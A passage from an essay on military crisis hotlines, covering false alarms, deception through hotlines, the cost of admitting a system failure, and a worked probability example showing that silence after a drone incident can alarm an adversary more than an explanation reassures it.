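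A false alarm can spread over a communication line. If Washington warns that one of its systems may be attacking, Beijing may raise its alert level, and American satellites will detect the change. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct a mistaken public alert about an incoming missile. Governments can reduce this danger by stating how sure they are of each warning and agreeing on a quick way to cancel it. They should also say what their own forces are doing, because the recipient will be watching those forces anyway.

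A government can use a crisis line to deceive. In 1962, Khrushchev assured Kennedy through a private intermediary that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, while ships were carrying them there. Leaders can lie through any channel, but a message over a crisis line may get more trust than it deserves, so officers should verify it.

Admitting a failure can expose a weakness. A navy that reports losing contact with its drones tells its opponent that the drones are vulnerable. Russia waited four days to accept foreign help after the submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000. To reveal less, a notice can describe what a system is doing without explaining why it failed, as in the invented case of the stolen weights. Leaving out the cause helps less when the failure itself leaves a gap in a country's defences, and some governments will then stay silent.

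Silence can be a signal too, as Beijing's unanswered calls have shown. A good line makes silence more alarming. Suppose that an American drone sinks a Chinese patrol boat, and Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that it was deliberate. They expect Washington to send an explanation in 90 percent of accidents and, as a lie, after 60 percent of attacks. If an explanation arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

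(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22 percent.

If none arrives, it rises to

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 63 percent.

With these invented figures, an explanation reassures Beijing only a little, but silence alarms it a lot. If the explanation had to include evidence Washington could fake after only 10 percent of attacks, giving it would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that it was attacked to about 5 percent, but silence would raise that estimate to 79 percent.

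Governments can let duty officers acknowledge every hotline message at once, without waiting for their leaders to decide on an answer. A receipt would show that the line works and that someone has read the message. Leaders could then refuse a conversation without appearing to prepare for war.
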